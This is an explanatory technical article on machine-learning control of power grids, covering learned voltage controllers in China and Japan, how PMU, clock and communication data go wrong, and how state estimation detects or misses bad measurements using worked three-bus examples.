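# Machine-Learning Control of Power Grids: How Faulty, Scarce and Insecure Data and Network Coupling Limit Its Reliability

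## How power grids are controlled and where machine learning is used

An electric power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that brings electricity from power plants to the people who use it. The transmission grid moves large amounts of power over long distances at high voltage. Distribution grids lower the voltage near towns and deliver the power to homes and businesses. Automatic devices do most of the moment-to-moment control on both, while operators in control rooms supervise them and make the slower decisions. *Learned controllers* now do some of this work too. A learned controller is software that acts on the grid, or advises an operator, using a rule that a training program fitted to data. Older control software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

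### Balance, voltage and line limits

Wires store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must supply every megawatt at the moment customers draw it. Grid frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, shows whether supply matches demand. It is normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators make up the difference from their rotational energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency across the whole interconnected system. If it falls by a percent or two, automatic devices start disconnecting customers.

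Voltage varies from place to place. Engineers express it "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a presentation on automatic grid control, uses 0.95 to 1.05 as the acceptable range. Low voltage can stall motors and, in the worst case, spread into a regional collapse, while high voltage damages insulation. Operators correct the voltage by changing the voltage set points of generators, switching capacitors and reactors in and out, and moving transformer taps, which change the voltage ratio between a transformer's two sides. Much of this is managing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment and delivers no net energy.

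Current heats a power line, and a hot conductor stretches and sags towards whatever is below it, so each line has a rating that limits how much current it should carry. Operators cannot choose which line the power takes, because it divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties. This makes it harder to keep every line within its rating.

A network of three buses is enough to show this. A bus is a node of the network, where lines, generators or loads connect. Buses 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle with one line on each side, and all three lines have the same reactance *x*, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. As long as voltages stay near nominal and losses are small, the flow from bus *i* to bus *j* is close to

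f(i→j) = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θ is the voltage angle, meaning how far the voltage wave at a bus runs ahead of a common reference. Now let a generator at bus 1 send 90 MW to customers at bus 3, with nothing produced or consumed at bus 2. Whatever flows into bus 2 must flow out again, so its angle lies exactly halfway between the other two. The direct line spans the full angle difference and each line on the detour spans half of it, so the direct line carries twice as much. The two routes together carry 90 MW, which gives 60 MW on line 1–3 and 30 MW through bus 2.

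Suppose line 1–3 could safely carry only 50 MW. The detour through bus 2 has spare capacity, but no valve exists to push power onto it. The operator can instead move some generation from bus 1 to bus 2, which engineers call redispatch. Power that enters at bus 2 and leaves at bus 3 splits by the same rule, with two thirds on line 2–3 and one third going through bus 1. Moving 30 MW of generation therefore takes 20 MW off line 1–3 and puts 10 MW back, which lowers the flow by 10 MW to 50 MW.

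On a grid with thousands of buses, a computer does the same arithmetic with the full equations. *Power flow* refers to both those equations and their solution. The solution consists of the voltages and line flows that result from the power entering and leaving at each bus and from the *topology*, which is how the switches connect the grid at that moment. An *operating point* is one combination of loads, generation and topology, together with the resulting voltages and flows.

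### Control by timescale

When lightning causes a short circuit on a line, a protective relay must automatically detect it and trip a circuit breaker, usually within a tenth of a second. Over the following seconds, turbine governors raise or lower output as the grid's frequency changes, and voltage regulators hold the voltage at the generators' terminals.

Slower layers sit on top of these. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), a paper on learned control in an East China control centre, describes the three-level voltage control hierarchy that France, Italy and China have built. At the first level, generator regulators respond within several seconds. The second level adjusts each zone's reactive power over several minutes to hold the voltage at a few selected "pilot" buses. The third recalculates the targets for those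 buses every fifteen minutes to several hours to cut transmission losses. A parallel system, automatic generation control, adjusts generator output to restore frequency and keep line flows on target.

Congestion management, the relief of overloaded lines, takes minutes. Operators do it through switching, redispatch and curtailment, which is an order to a plant to produce less. They try to act before a line overloads because they follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. A flow that is acceptable now may therefore still be too high if it would overload a neighbouring line after an outage.

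Countries differ in how much of the slower work they automate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) described transmission voltage control as a job done mainly by human operators. The East China control centre already had an automatic system doing it around the clock.

### One pass through the control loop

Suppose the load at bus 3 of the triangle rises on a hot afternoon. At each substation, instrument transformers scale thousands of volts and hundreds of amperes down to signals a meter can handle. A communication link carries the readings to the control centre, where SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers measurements and switch positions every few seconds. Some substations also have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report time-stamped voltage and current, typically 30 or 60 times a second.

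The readings never agree perfectly, so a state estimation program uses redundant measurements to calculate the most likely voltages across the grid. A test called bad-data detection removes readings that fit the grid model too poorly. The resulting estimate shows line 1–3 above its rating. An operator or an optimisation program then instructs the two power plants to shift 30 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, and the next round of measurements shows whether the flow has come down.

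A learned model can enter at any of these points. It can identify a fault from the waveform at the sensor, flag a bad data stream, or fill a gap in the data. It can replace the state estimator, forecast the load at bus 3 an hour ahead, or propose or order the 30 MW shift. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a review for the US Department of Energy by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), describes research on nearly all of these uses. Practice is more conservative. For example, the German transmission operator 50Hertz used weighted least squares, the classical method, in a new open-source state estimator that it developed and deployed, according to *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* by de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026). The report surveys 84 papers that engineers submitted to the 2026 session of CIGRE, an international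 association for large power systems.

How people use a model's output matters at least as much for reliability as where the model sits in the control loop. A forecast feeds into other calculations, and operators hold reserves because forecasts can be wrong. Advice names a specific set point or switch, and an operator can refuse it, though a busy operator may accept it with little checking. When software acts without an operator, only other software and the protective relays can protect the equipment from a bad output. The choice among these uses depends partly on speed, since a redispatch order can wait for a phone call but nobody can review a relay's decision in fifty milliseconds.

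### Two ways of learning

In supervised learning, a training program uses examples that each come with the right answer, called the label. Chen and colleagues write the task as finding a function *f*: X → Y from inputs to labels. The function, often a neural network, contains many adjustable values. The program compares the function's outputs with the labels, changes the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole set of examples. For load forecasting, the labels are already in the historical record. The inputs are the weather, the hour and recent demand, and the label is the demand that followed. Labels for control are harder to get, because the record contains what operators did, which may not have been the best action. Someone must first work out a good action for each example.

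Reinforcement learning needs no labels. It trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. At each step the controller receives the state of the grid and outputs an action, and the simulator returns the new state and a reward. The training program estimates, for each state *s* and action *a*, the total reward to expect from there on,

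Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. It then shifts the controller towards actions with a high Q. Early in training most actions are bad ones, which is the reason for the simulator: the same experiments on a physical grid would cut off customers. In Shi and Wang's first demonstration, the simulated grid had 14 buses and five generators, and each episode changed the loads at random to between 60 and 120 percent of normal. The controller started with no model of the network and needed some 10,000 episodes before it dealt competently with voltage violations.

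*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used 10,433 snapshots of the grid of Jiangsu, a coastal Chinese province, from January to March 2020. The controller had to choose a voltage set point for every power plant to bring all bus voltages and line flows back within limits, and a power-flow program calculated the result. The reward combined a penalty that grew with the size of the violations with a bonus for fixing all of them. Convergence depended almost entirely on the bonus. Training with the graded penalty never converged without it, but took about 900 steps when the bonus was 80 or more. Even a flat penalty of −1 per step, which is the same however bad the violation is, was enough once the bonus was large.

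If only the successful steps teach the controller anything, it may not need reinforcement learning, so the team tried training one without it. They let a program apply random set points until something worked, kept about 20,000 successful pairs of grid state and action, and trained a network on them by supervised learning. On 1,000 held-out test snapshots, this imitation learner left 21 cases unsolved and the reinforcement-learning controller left 22. Both fixed the others in a single step. Random guessing left only 13 unsolved but needed about twelve attempts per case. The result suggests that voltage correction, set up this way, is a one-step problem that gains little from a method designed for long sequences of decisions. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the team divided the snapshots at random, so the training and test cases come from the same winter weeks and neither set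 includes a summer peak.

### What operators were running in 2025 and 2026

In daily grid operation, machine learning is easiest to find in forecasting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, lists its current applications, which include a tool that forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible loads and another that looks for anomalies in market prices. De Oliveira and colleagues report that MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses machine learning to forecast how uncertain the coming hours are and sets its reserve requirements accordingly. They also describe a Korean system that predicts load up to ten days ahead and accounts for rooftop solar panels that are not metered separately.

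The best documented learned controller on a live grid advises operators in Nagano, in central Japan. Long lines carry power from large plants through the region, and solar generation has made the voltage fluctuate more. The older method fixed generator voltages in advance for the most severe conditions, so capacitors, reactors and transformer taps made most of the adjustments and wore out. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes the replacement. Engineers at the local network company, Chubu Electric Power Grid, calculated the optimal equipment settings offline for a year of historical grid data and trained models to reproduce them. This is supervised learning with computed labels, similar to the Jiangsu imitation learner. Since 16 May 2023, the models have used live data to recommend settings to operators.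 The switched devices and taps now operate much less often, and voltages stay within their targets. These results are the company's own assessment, since all three authors work for Chubu.

Jiangsu is the case people cite for a learned controller that acts on a power grid. The project grew out of Grid Mind, whose developers worked at a Californian research institute connected with the State Grid Corporation of China. In June 2019 Shi and Wang described a plan in which software would turn SCADA and PMU data into a suggested action with its expected effect, and a supervisor would verify the suggestion before the command went out. They expected the system to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of an operating "robot" in the long term. A prototype reached the control centre of the provincial grid company. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents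 for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, it exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the control-centre software that holds the state estimator, and produced an answer in under 20 milliseconds. However, the evidence for its effectiveness consists of numerical studies on real snapshots of the grid, not voltages measured after a command had reached a generator.

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* describes a learned controller for a province it does not name. The algorithm and the five-minute cycle match those in Jiangsu, and some of the data come from the same months of 2020, but one of the authors worked for the grid company of neighbouring Zhejiang. In a test on roughly 3,000 snapshots, the controller cleared every voltage violation left by the existing automatic voltage control in at most two rounds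 of adjustment. A version that also aimed at efficiency cut transmission losses by about 1 percent. However, the same commercial power-flow software was used to train the controller and to score it. The design includes a power-flow check of each action before it is implemented, and the paper recommends retraining every day. Learned controllers have run on live data in at least one Chinese control room, but it remains unclear whether one has ever changed a set point there without a person's approval.

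Most other work on reinforcement learning for grids stays in simulation. In the benchmark *RL2Grid* (2025), which compares such controllers on simulated networks, the successful ones tend to keep spare capacity on the lines by actively reconfiguring the topology. Grid operators may not welcome this active reconfiguration. One paper summarised by de Oliveira and colleagues drew on interviews with European transmission operators and concluded that many promising academic methods for topology optimisation fail in practice because they ignore constraints such as N-1 security, voltage limits and whether crews can carry out the switching.

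Planning tools are separate from control tools, although news coverage often conflates the two. An interconnection study, for example, calculates whether a new power plant or data centre can join the grid without overloading it. An error in such a study can do harm, but engineers have months to find it. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for this kind of planning. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission covers both categories. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists, among the tools it funds, some for speeding up interconnection studies, managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time. This funding is for development and is not yet evidence of how the tools perform on a grid. ERCOT (2025) also has a research roadmap to 2028 that includes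 machine-learning models for optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within all the limits. Grid operators solve versions of it both in planning studies and every few minutes for live dispatch, so these models could be used for either planning or control.

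## How sensor, clock, communication and controller data go wrong

A reading passes through instrument transformers, meters and communication links before it reaches a model. PMU data also pass through a *phasor data concentrator*, which merges the streams of many PMUs into one. Training data usually come from archived copies of the readings. The control centre interprets the readings using its own records of the grid's switches, settings and lines. Errors can enter at every step, and many look like ordinary measurements.

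### Instrument transformers

An instrument transformer with a slightly wrong ratio gives all its readings the same bias. Suppose one reads 2 percent high at a bus whose true voltage is 0.94 per unit. The control centre receives 0.96, which is above the lower limit of 0.95, so no alarm sounds. A model trained on years of such readings learns the bias as if it were a property of the bus, and its predictions become wrong once a crew replaces the transformer.

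A more drastic fault is the loss of a phase. Power lines carry three alternating voltages, each a third of a cycle behind the last, and a blown fuse in the measuring circuit can remove one of them from the data while the line itself works normally. PMUs commonly combine the three into a single *positive-sequence* voltage,

V₁ = (Vₐ + aV_b + a²V_c) / 3

where multiplying by *a* turns a phase through 120 degrees, so that the three line up before the PMU adds them. On a balanced grid each phase contributes a third of the total, so losing one lowers V₁ from 1.0 to about 0.67 per unit. A model that receives only V₁ gets what looks like a severe voltage drop. The separate phases would reveal the error, because two would be normal and one would stay at zero for hours, whereas relays clear a real short circuit in a fraction of a second. Archives often lack the separate phases, however. In the field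 data that Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Using Synchrophasor Status Word as Data Quality Indicator*, analysed, 99 of 188 PMUs had only positive-sequence values.

### Clocks

A PMU measures voltage angle against a common time reference, which normally comes from GPS satellites. A clock error of Δt therefore produces an angle error of

Δθ = 360° × f × Δt

where *f* is the grid frequency. At 60 Hz, one millisecond amounts to 21.6 degrees. If the true angle difference across line 1–3 of the triangle is 10 degrees, a clock error of 0.46 milliseconds at one end can double the flow calculated from the angles or reduce it to zero. The voltage magnitudes from the same PMU stay correct, so they give no hint of the problem.

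When a PMU loses the GPS signal, it relies on its internal clock, which slowly drifts. *Internal clock errors in synchrophasor ambient data* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2024) lists GPS loss among the most significant impairments of PMU data, together with instrument-transformer failure and data drop-off. The paper covers errors in the internal clock and how to correct them afterwards.

Time stamps can also disagree even when every clock is right. Cheng and colleagues found three rounding conventions among PMUs that report 30 times a second, so the same instant could appear in the archive as 0.13333, 0.133 or 0.132 seconds. A program that merges streams by exact time stamp would treat these as three different moments and record gaps where no data were missing.

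Clocks in the control centre can also be wrong. *NERC Lessons Learned* (Dajewski, 2025) describes a case published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large grids. After a company replaced a failed GPS clock in its SCADA network, workstations began to show different times. The next day, staff forced the servers to use the new clock and lost the connections for monitoring and control. The new clock was 1,024 weeks, or almost twenty years, slow. GPS counts weeks with a counter that restarts after 1,024, so a receiver that doesn't account for a restart is wrong by that amount. Because the error is a whole number of weeks, the time of day and the weekday look right. One lesson was to check the date as well as the time after any change of clock.

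### Networks and concentrators

A concentrator lines up readings by time stamp, so it needs a limit on how long it waits for the slowest one. *A Survey on Synchrophasor Data Quality and Cybersecurity Challenges* (2018) describes how waiting longer or resending lost packets makes the data more complete but delays them. An application cannot tell a late reading from a lost one. A damaged PMU, a busy network or a database error can all leave the same gap in the data.

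Backup links help only while they are independent of the main link. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes how a transmission company took a microwave path out of service for planned work and moved its circuits to a fibre-optic path. The fibre path then failed, which affected some relay communications and the monitoring and control of several substations.

A concentrator may insert filler where readings are missing. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) explains that the concentrator should mark this filler in the data's status bits. Filler is easy to find when it is an explicit "not a number", but harder to find when it is an interpolated value. If the archive drops the status bits from interpolated data, a model trains on a smooth line for a period when the grid may have had a disturbance.

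Concentrators can also distort data that arrive intact. *Assessment of Impact of Data Quality on PMU Based Applications* (2015) lists aliasing among the causes of bad data. For example, if a concentrator reduces a stream from 60 to 30 frames a second by dropping every other frame, a 25 Hz oscillation appears as a 5 Hz one, and a model could not recover the true frequency. The same paper notes that outliers, unlike missing data, are not flagged, and that real grid faults cause outliers too. A cleaning program that deletes every extreme value may therefore delete the rare events that are most useful for training a fault detector.

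### What 188 PMUs recorded in 2016 and 2017

Cheng and colleagues produced the most detailed public count of these faults by scanning 11 terabytes of data from 188 PMUs in the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of the eastern half of the United States. The recordings date from 2016 and 2017, so they are old evidence about today's equipment. They come from a collection that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, prepared for research on machine learning. *FOA 1861 Data Curation Overview* (Banning, Follum and Andersen, 2021) describes how the laboratory merged data from several transmission operators and removed identifying details.

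Most of the PMUs were missing 5 to 20 percent of the key measurements over the two years: voltage, current, their angles, frequency and its rate of change. A few had no data at all for particular measurements. Cheng and colleagues blame system configuration for most of the gaps and consider them fixable.

Eighteen PMUs reported a frequency of exactly 60 Hz, four of them constantly and fourteen intermittently. Real frequency always fluctuates slightly, so a flat 60 Hz is not a real measurement. Tests for out-of-range values miss this error because 60 Hz is within the normal range.

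In July 2016, up to 57 PMUs may have had their channels mixed up, with voltage readings in the fields for current or frequency. (The paper's breakdown by voltage level adds up to 56.) The cause remained unclear. The archive also held two copies of one hour of data from 79 PMUs, recorded in May 2017. All 79 used the same time-stamp format, which suggests the mistake occurred in storage or packaging rather than in the PMUs. Duplicates do little harm to a live controller, but if one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test will overstate the model's accuracy.

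The search for unreasonable values caught only voltages below zero or above twice nominal, currents above a million amperes, and frequencies below zero or above 70 Hz. A frequency of 65 Hz, far outside what a large grid could sustain, would have passed. The study therefore measures how often absurd values occur but misses moderately wrong ones.

### Why quality flags make a poor filter

Every block of PMU data begins with a 16-bit *status word*. Some bits indicate errors or an unsynchronised clock, and others mark events such as a configuration change. A status word of zero should mean good data, so an obvious way to clean a training set is to keep only the rows where it is zero.

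Cheng and colleagues compared the status words with the faults they had found. The status word was zero in 84.75 percent of cases where some of the key measurements were missing, 51.31 percent where all of them were missing, and 99.76 percent where values were unreasonable. A filter on the status word would therefore remove only about 24 of every 10,000 unreasonable readings.

Part of the 84.75 percent may be harmless. If a company never configured a PMU to send current measurements, their absence is not a malfunction, and the PMU has no error to report. This does not explain negative voltages.

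The flags are unreliable for several reasons. Most non-zero status words in the data concerned clock synchronisation, yet fewer than half of the PMUs set their error bits when their clocks were out of sync. The 2005 and 2011 versions of the technical standard give some of the bits different meanings, and concentrators can rewrite bits in transit. A single status word also covers the whole block, including both voltage and current, so it cannot show that only the current is wrong.

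Manufacturers probably interpret the standard differently, so a filter may remove much of the data from one maker's PMUs and almost none from another's. The training set then represents some parts of the grid better than others. Using the status word as a training label is worse, because a bad-data detector would learn to classify nearly all absurd readings as good. A live controller that hands over to a human only when a flag appears would keep running through most of these faults.

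### Evidence since the 188-PMU study

*A Multi-Criteria Method for Continuous PMU Data Quality Evaluation* (Lira, Los and Volskis, 2026), a paper for the 2026 CIGRE session, reports that filtering on the standard's quality bits alone would still let some outliers through. Lira, Los and Volskis work for ONS, Brazil's national grid operator. Their method combines several criteria and sends only data from high-quality PMUs to control-room displays and alarms. They report that it deals with nearly all known PMU data problems on the Brazilian grid, though this is the operator's assessment of its own method.

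Data faults are also harder to trace in a large system. Russia's wide-area measurement system includes more than 1,300 PMUs and concentrators, some of them thousands of kilometres from the control centre. Software tracks lost data, delays and dropped frames, but finding the cause of each problem by hand has become very laborious, so engineers are developing neural networks to do it.

Researchers in the United States can now test their models on real data faults. In *An Open-Access Repository of Synchrophasor Data Quality Examples*, Biswas, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched two years of PMU data from several US utilities for faults, labelled them, and published them in the Grid Event Signature Library, hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The examples may be as old as the 188-PMU data, because the team works at PNNL and Follum (2022), in *Synchrophasor Measurements in the Event Signature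 Library*, had proposed publishing measurements from PNNL's earlier collection in this library. The repository is still useful because developers otherwise tend to test their models by deleting values at random, and real gaps rarely look like that.

Biswas and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to tell clock errors from real grid disturbances, and it reached an F1 score of 0.999. This is encouraging for one well-defined fault with labelled examples, but a control centre must recognise many kinds of fault at once, including unlabelled ones. In a second demonstration, coarse rounding and intermittent anomalies increased the typical error in estimating when an event began by one to four seconds, or 30 to 120 frames at 30 frames a second.

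### Wrong records in the control centre

A controller with perfect measurements can still make mistakes if its grid model is wrong. In the triangle example, 90 MW goes from bus 1 to bus 3, and the direct line has a limit of 50 MW. Suppose a crew has opened line 1–2 but the control centre's record still shows it closed. The direct line now carries all 90 MW, but a controller that relies on the record calculates 60 MW. It shifts 30 MW of generation to bus 2, which by its calculation should reduce the flow to 50 MW. The real flow falls only to 60 MW, so the line remains overloaded by a fifth. The controller or another program could detect the error by comparing the calculated flow with a meter reading from the line.

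Wrong line parameters cause smaller errors that last longer. If new equipment has lowered the reactance of line 1–3 by 20 percent and nobody has updated the database, the line carries about 64 MW where the model predicts 60. The error is in the same direction every day. A simulator built from the same database has the same error, so testing a learned controller there cannot reveal it.

Records of transformer taps and set points go out of date in a similar way. A common type of tap changer alters the voltage ratio by 0.625 percent per step, so a record that is four steps behind is wrong by 2.5 percent, a quarter of the width of the acceptable voltage range. For set points, the database may hold the value the controller ordered rather than the one the plant applied. If a plant fails to carry out a command to raise its voltage, the log shows the command followed by no change in the grid, and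 a model trained on that log learns that the command has no effect.

No published count exists of how often each of these records is wrong, but NERC's statistics include the most serious cases. According to its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), control centres lost state estimation or contingency analysis, the program that calculates the effect of each possible outage, in ten reported events in 2024, up from six in 2023. The main cause was the modelling of neighbouring grids. Many companies have extended their models beyond their own territory, so they depend on other companies to announce new or removed substations in time. The ten events were all losses of function, so the count leaves out wrong parameters that still let the program find a solution.

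### How often control centres lose their data

Operators can lose all their data at once when the control centre's own systems fail. NERC counted 42 reported failures of energy management systems across North America in 2024, up from 33 the year before, although the trend since 2020 was downward. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

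From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992 percent of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year. These figures leave out short interruptions because the mandatory reporting rule covers a complete loss of monitoring or control only if it lasts at least 30 continuous minutes, according to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020*. A learned controller that runs every five minutes, like the one in Jiangsu, would miss about fifteen cycles in an average reported outage, and could miss five in a row without anyone having to file a report.

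Software was the most common cause over the five years, followed by communication and maintenance problems. In some of the 2024 failures, companies that had their servers at one control centre and their operators at another lost the connection between them because an encrypted link failed or its software licence expired. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a presentation on one such failure by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, recommends keeping the servers and the operations staff at the same site.

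NERC published its next annual assessment in June 2026. The American Public Power Association's summary (2026) focuses on generator outages, data centres and batteries and has no new figures on lost monitoring. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reviewed five losses of SCADA or energy management systems, which lasted about 79 minutes on average.

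The Texas figures also show that a state estimator can keep finding solutions when measurements are missing. Measurements were available about 96 percent of the time overall, but only 92.4 percent of the time at the points most critical to state estimation. ERCOT's estimator still found a solution in more than 99.98 percent of its runs. Redundant measurements make this possible, which is a strength of the method. But a learned controller that takes its input from the estimator receives a complete set of voltages either way, and the voltages alone do not show which of them are based on little data.

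The table below lists faults in order from sensor to control centre. Where no study has measured how long a fault lasts, the entry gives what ends it.

| Fault | What reaches the model | How long it lasts | Is it flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased instrument transformer | Plausible values, all slightly too high or too low | Until recalibration or replacement | No |
| Lost phase in the measuring circuit | Positive-sequence voltage about a third too low | Until repair | Not reliably |
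| PMU clock out of sync | Wrong angles with correct magnitudes | Seconds to hours | Often, but PMUs differ in which bits they set |
| Inconsistent time-stamp rounding | Apparent gaps when streams are merged | Until someone converts the time stamps | No |
| Flat 60 Hz | A perfectly normal frequency | Intermittent, or the full two years of the study | No dedicated flag |
| Lost or late data | Blanks or filler | From a single frame to hours | 15 percent of the time if some key measurements are missing, 49 percent if all are |
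| Misplaced channels | Voltage values in the current or frequency field | Seen in July 2016 | No dedicated flag |
| Duplicated data | The same readings twice | Permanent in the archive | No |
| Wrong switch or tap position | Correct measurements with the wrong grid model | Until the record is corrected | Only if another program finds a contradiction |
| Outdated line parameters or neighbour's model | Small, steady errors in calculated flows | Until someone updates the database | Rarely, unless state estimation fails |
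| Control-centre outage | No new data, or old values that no longer change | 77 minutes on average among reported events | Usually obvious to operators |

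## How control centres check measurements, and which errors pass

Power obeys circuit laws, so accurate readings from different places on a grid must be consistent with each other. If 30 MW flows into a bus that has no generation or load, 30 MW must flow out. Control centres use these relationships to check their data, which matters because quality flags miss many faults.

*Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) describes how local staff used to phone their readings in to a control centre, where engineers tried to solve the circuit equations for the voltages. The equations never had an exact solution, because every meter was slightly off and the readings came from slightly different moments. In the late 1960s, Fred Schweppe and others proposed finding the voltages that best fit all the readings, and most control centres still do this.

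### Weighted least squares

State estimation starts from the model

z = h(x) + e

where *z* is the list of readings and *x* is the state of the grid, meaning the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. The function *h* contains the power-flow equations and gives the readings that perfect meters would produce in state *x*. The errors are *e*. The estimator looks for the state that minimises

J = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

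where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter *i*, the typical size of its error. Dividing by it gives accurate meters more weight. The difference that remains between a reading and its best-fit value is the *residual*.

The approximate flow formula used for the three-bus triangle makes *h* linear. Engineers write it as *Hx*, where *H* is a matrix of fixed numbers, and one calculation gives the best fit. The full equations are non-linear, so the software solves a series of linear approximations, which may converge to a poor solution or fail to converge.

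The grid must also be *observable*, meaning that the readings suffice to determine the state. Checking the readings for errors requires more than this minimum. With *m* readings, *n* unknowns and normally distributed errors, J at the best fit follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Engineers pick a threshold that ordinary noise would exceed only, say, 5 percent of the time. If J exceeds it, at least one reading is probably bad.

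### A faulty meter on the three-bus network

In the triangle, lines 1–2 and 2–3 carry 30 MW each and line 1–3 carries 60 MW. Suppose each line has a meter whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the meter on line 1–3 wrongly reads 75 MW. The estimator has no information about what bus 2 produces or consumes.

Three readings and two unknown angles allow one check, that the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 add up to the flow on line 1–3. The measured sum and the measured flow on line 1–3 differ by 15 MW. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly, giving estimates of 35, 35 and 70 MW, so each residual is 5 MW in size. Then J = 3 × 5²/2² = 18.75, far above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84.

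The test has detected the error but cannot locate it, because the residuals would be the same if the meter on line 1–3 were right and either of the other meters read 15 MW too low. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) uses the term "critical set" for a group of readings in which bad data can be detected but not traced to a particular reading.

Now add a meter for the load at bus 3, which correctly reads 90 MW. J rises to 37.5, against a threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, and the residuals now differ. Comparing them fairly requires one more step, because the best fit follows some readings more closely than others. The software divides each residual by its own expected standard deviation, which is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of

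Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ

where *R* is a diagonal matrix of the meters' error variances. The results are *normalised residuals*, shown here by size:

| Meter | True value (MW) | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1–2 | 30 | 30 | 35 | −5 | 4.3 |
| Line 2–3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Line 1–3 | 60 | 75 | 65 | +10 | 6.1 |
| Load at bus 3 | 90 | 90 | 95 | −5 | 4.3 |

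*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification* (2022) gives a normalised residual of 3 as the threshold for suspecting a meter. Three of the four readings exceed it here, although only one meter is faulty. The software therefore removes only the reading with the largest normalised residual and estimates again. The other three readings fit perfectly and give a flow of 60 MW on line 1–3. As *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) explains, the software can also correct the bad reading by subtracting its estimated error. Here the residual of 10 MW is two thirds of the error, so the correction is 15 MW.

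### Errors that look like another grid state

Some errors leave no residual at all. Suppose the readings contain an extra error of the form *Hc*, where *c* is any change in the grid's state. The best fit then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residuals become

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what they were before. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this to show how an attacker could deceive a control centre, but it holds for accidental errors too. A stricter threshold does not help, because the error adds nothing to J.

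Suppose the four meters read 10, 40, 50 and 90 MW. The load meter is right, but the line meters are wrong by −20, +10 and −10 MW. The readings match the values the grid would have if an operator had moved 30 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, so every residual is zero. Line 1–3 appears to be at its 50 MW limit but actually carries 60 MW. A meter on the generation at bus 2 would expose the error.

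Three independent faults are unlikely to combine this way, so a shared cause is more plausible. For example, if a wrong scaling factor in the control centre raises every power reading by 5 percent, the readings still fit the linear model perfectly, because they match a grid with 5 percent more power flowing everywhere.

Two faults can also make the test reject the wrong meter. Suppose the meters on line 1–2 and on the load both read 15 MW too low, so that the four readings are 15, 30, 60 and 75. The residuals are −5, 0, +10 and −5, identical to those in the table. The software removes the correct reading from line 1–3, and the remaining readings are perfectly consistent with a flow of 45 MW on that line, which actually carries 60 MW. Liu, Ning and Reiter describe such "interacting" bad measurements as a known weakness of the largest-residual test. Engineers have developed more elaborate searches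 for them, but without further information, no search can separate two explanations that produce the same residuals.

Even a single error is usually partly hidden. *Uncertainty Error Modeling for Non-Linear State Estimation* (2022) splits measurement error into a detectable component, which appears in the residuals, and an undetectable one, which shifts the estimate. With only the three line meters, 5 MW of the 15 MW error on line 1–3 appears in that meter's residual and the other 10 MW shifts the estimate. An error of 6 MW, three times the meter's standard deviation, would give J = 3 if the other readings were perfect, so it would pass the test and shift the estimate by 4 MW.

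The extreme case is a *critical measurement*, a reading without which the grid would not be observable. If the triangle had meters only on lines 1–2 and 1–3, both would be critical. Giannakis and colleagues explain that the residual of a critical measurement is always zero, so the estimator has to accept any value it receives.

### Wrong switch positions and missing meters

The estimator builds *H* from the recorded topology, so a wrong record can make correct readings look faulty. If line 1–2 is open but recorded as closed, as in the earlier example, the four meters correctly read 0, 0, 90 and 90. J is 675, so the test detects a problem. The largest normalised residual, 26, is for the meter on line 1–2.

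The software therefore discards the only reading that directly shows the line carries no power. The other readings fit perfectly, but only to a grid in which line 1–2 carries 90 MW to a nonexistent customer at bus 2. Giannakis and colleagues note that topology errors can be hard to identify even when they cause large residuals. If line 1–2 had no meter, the software would raise no alarm.

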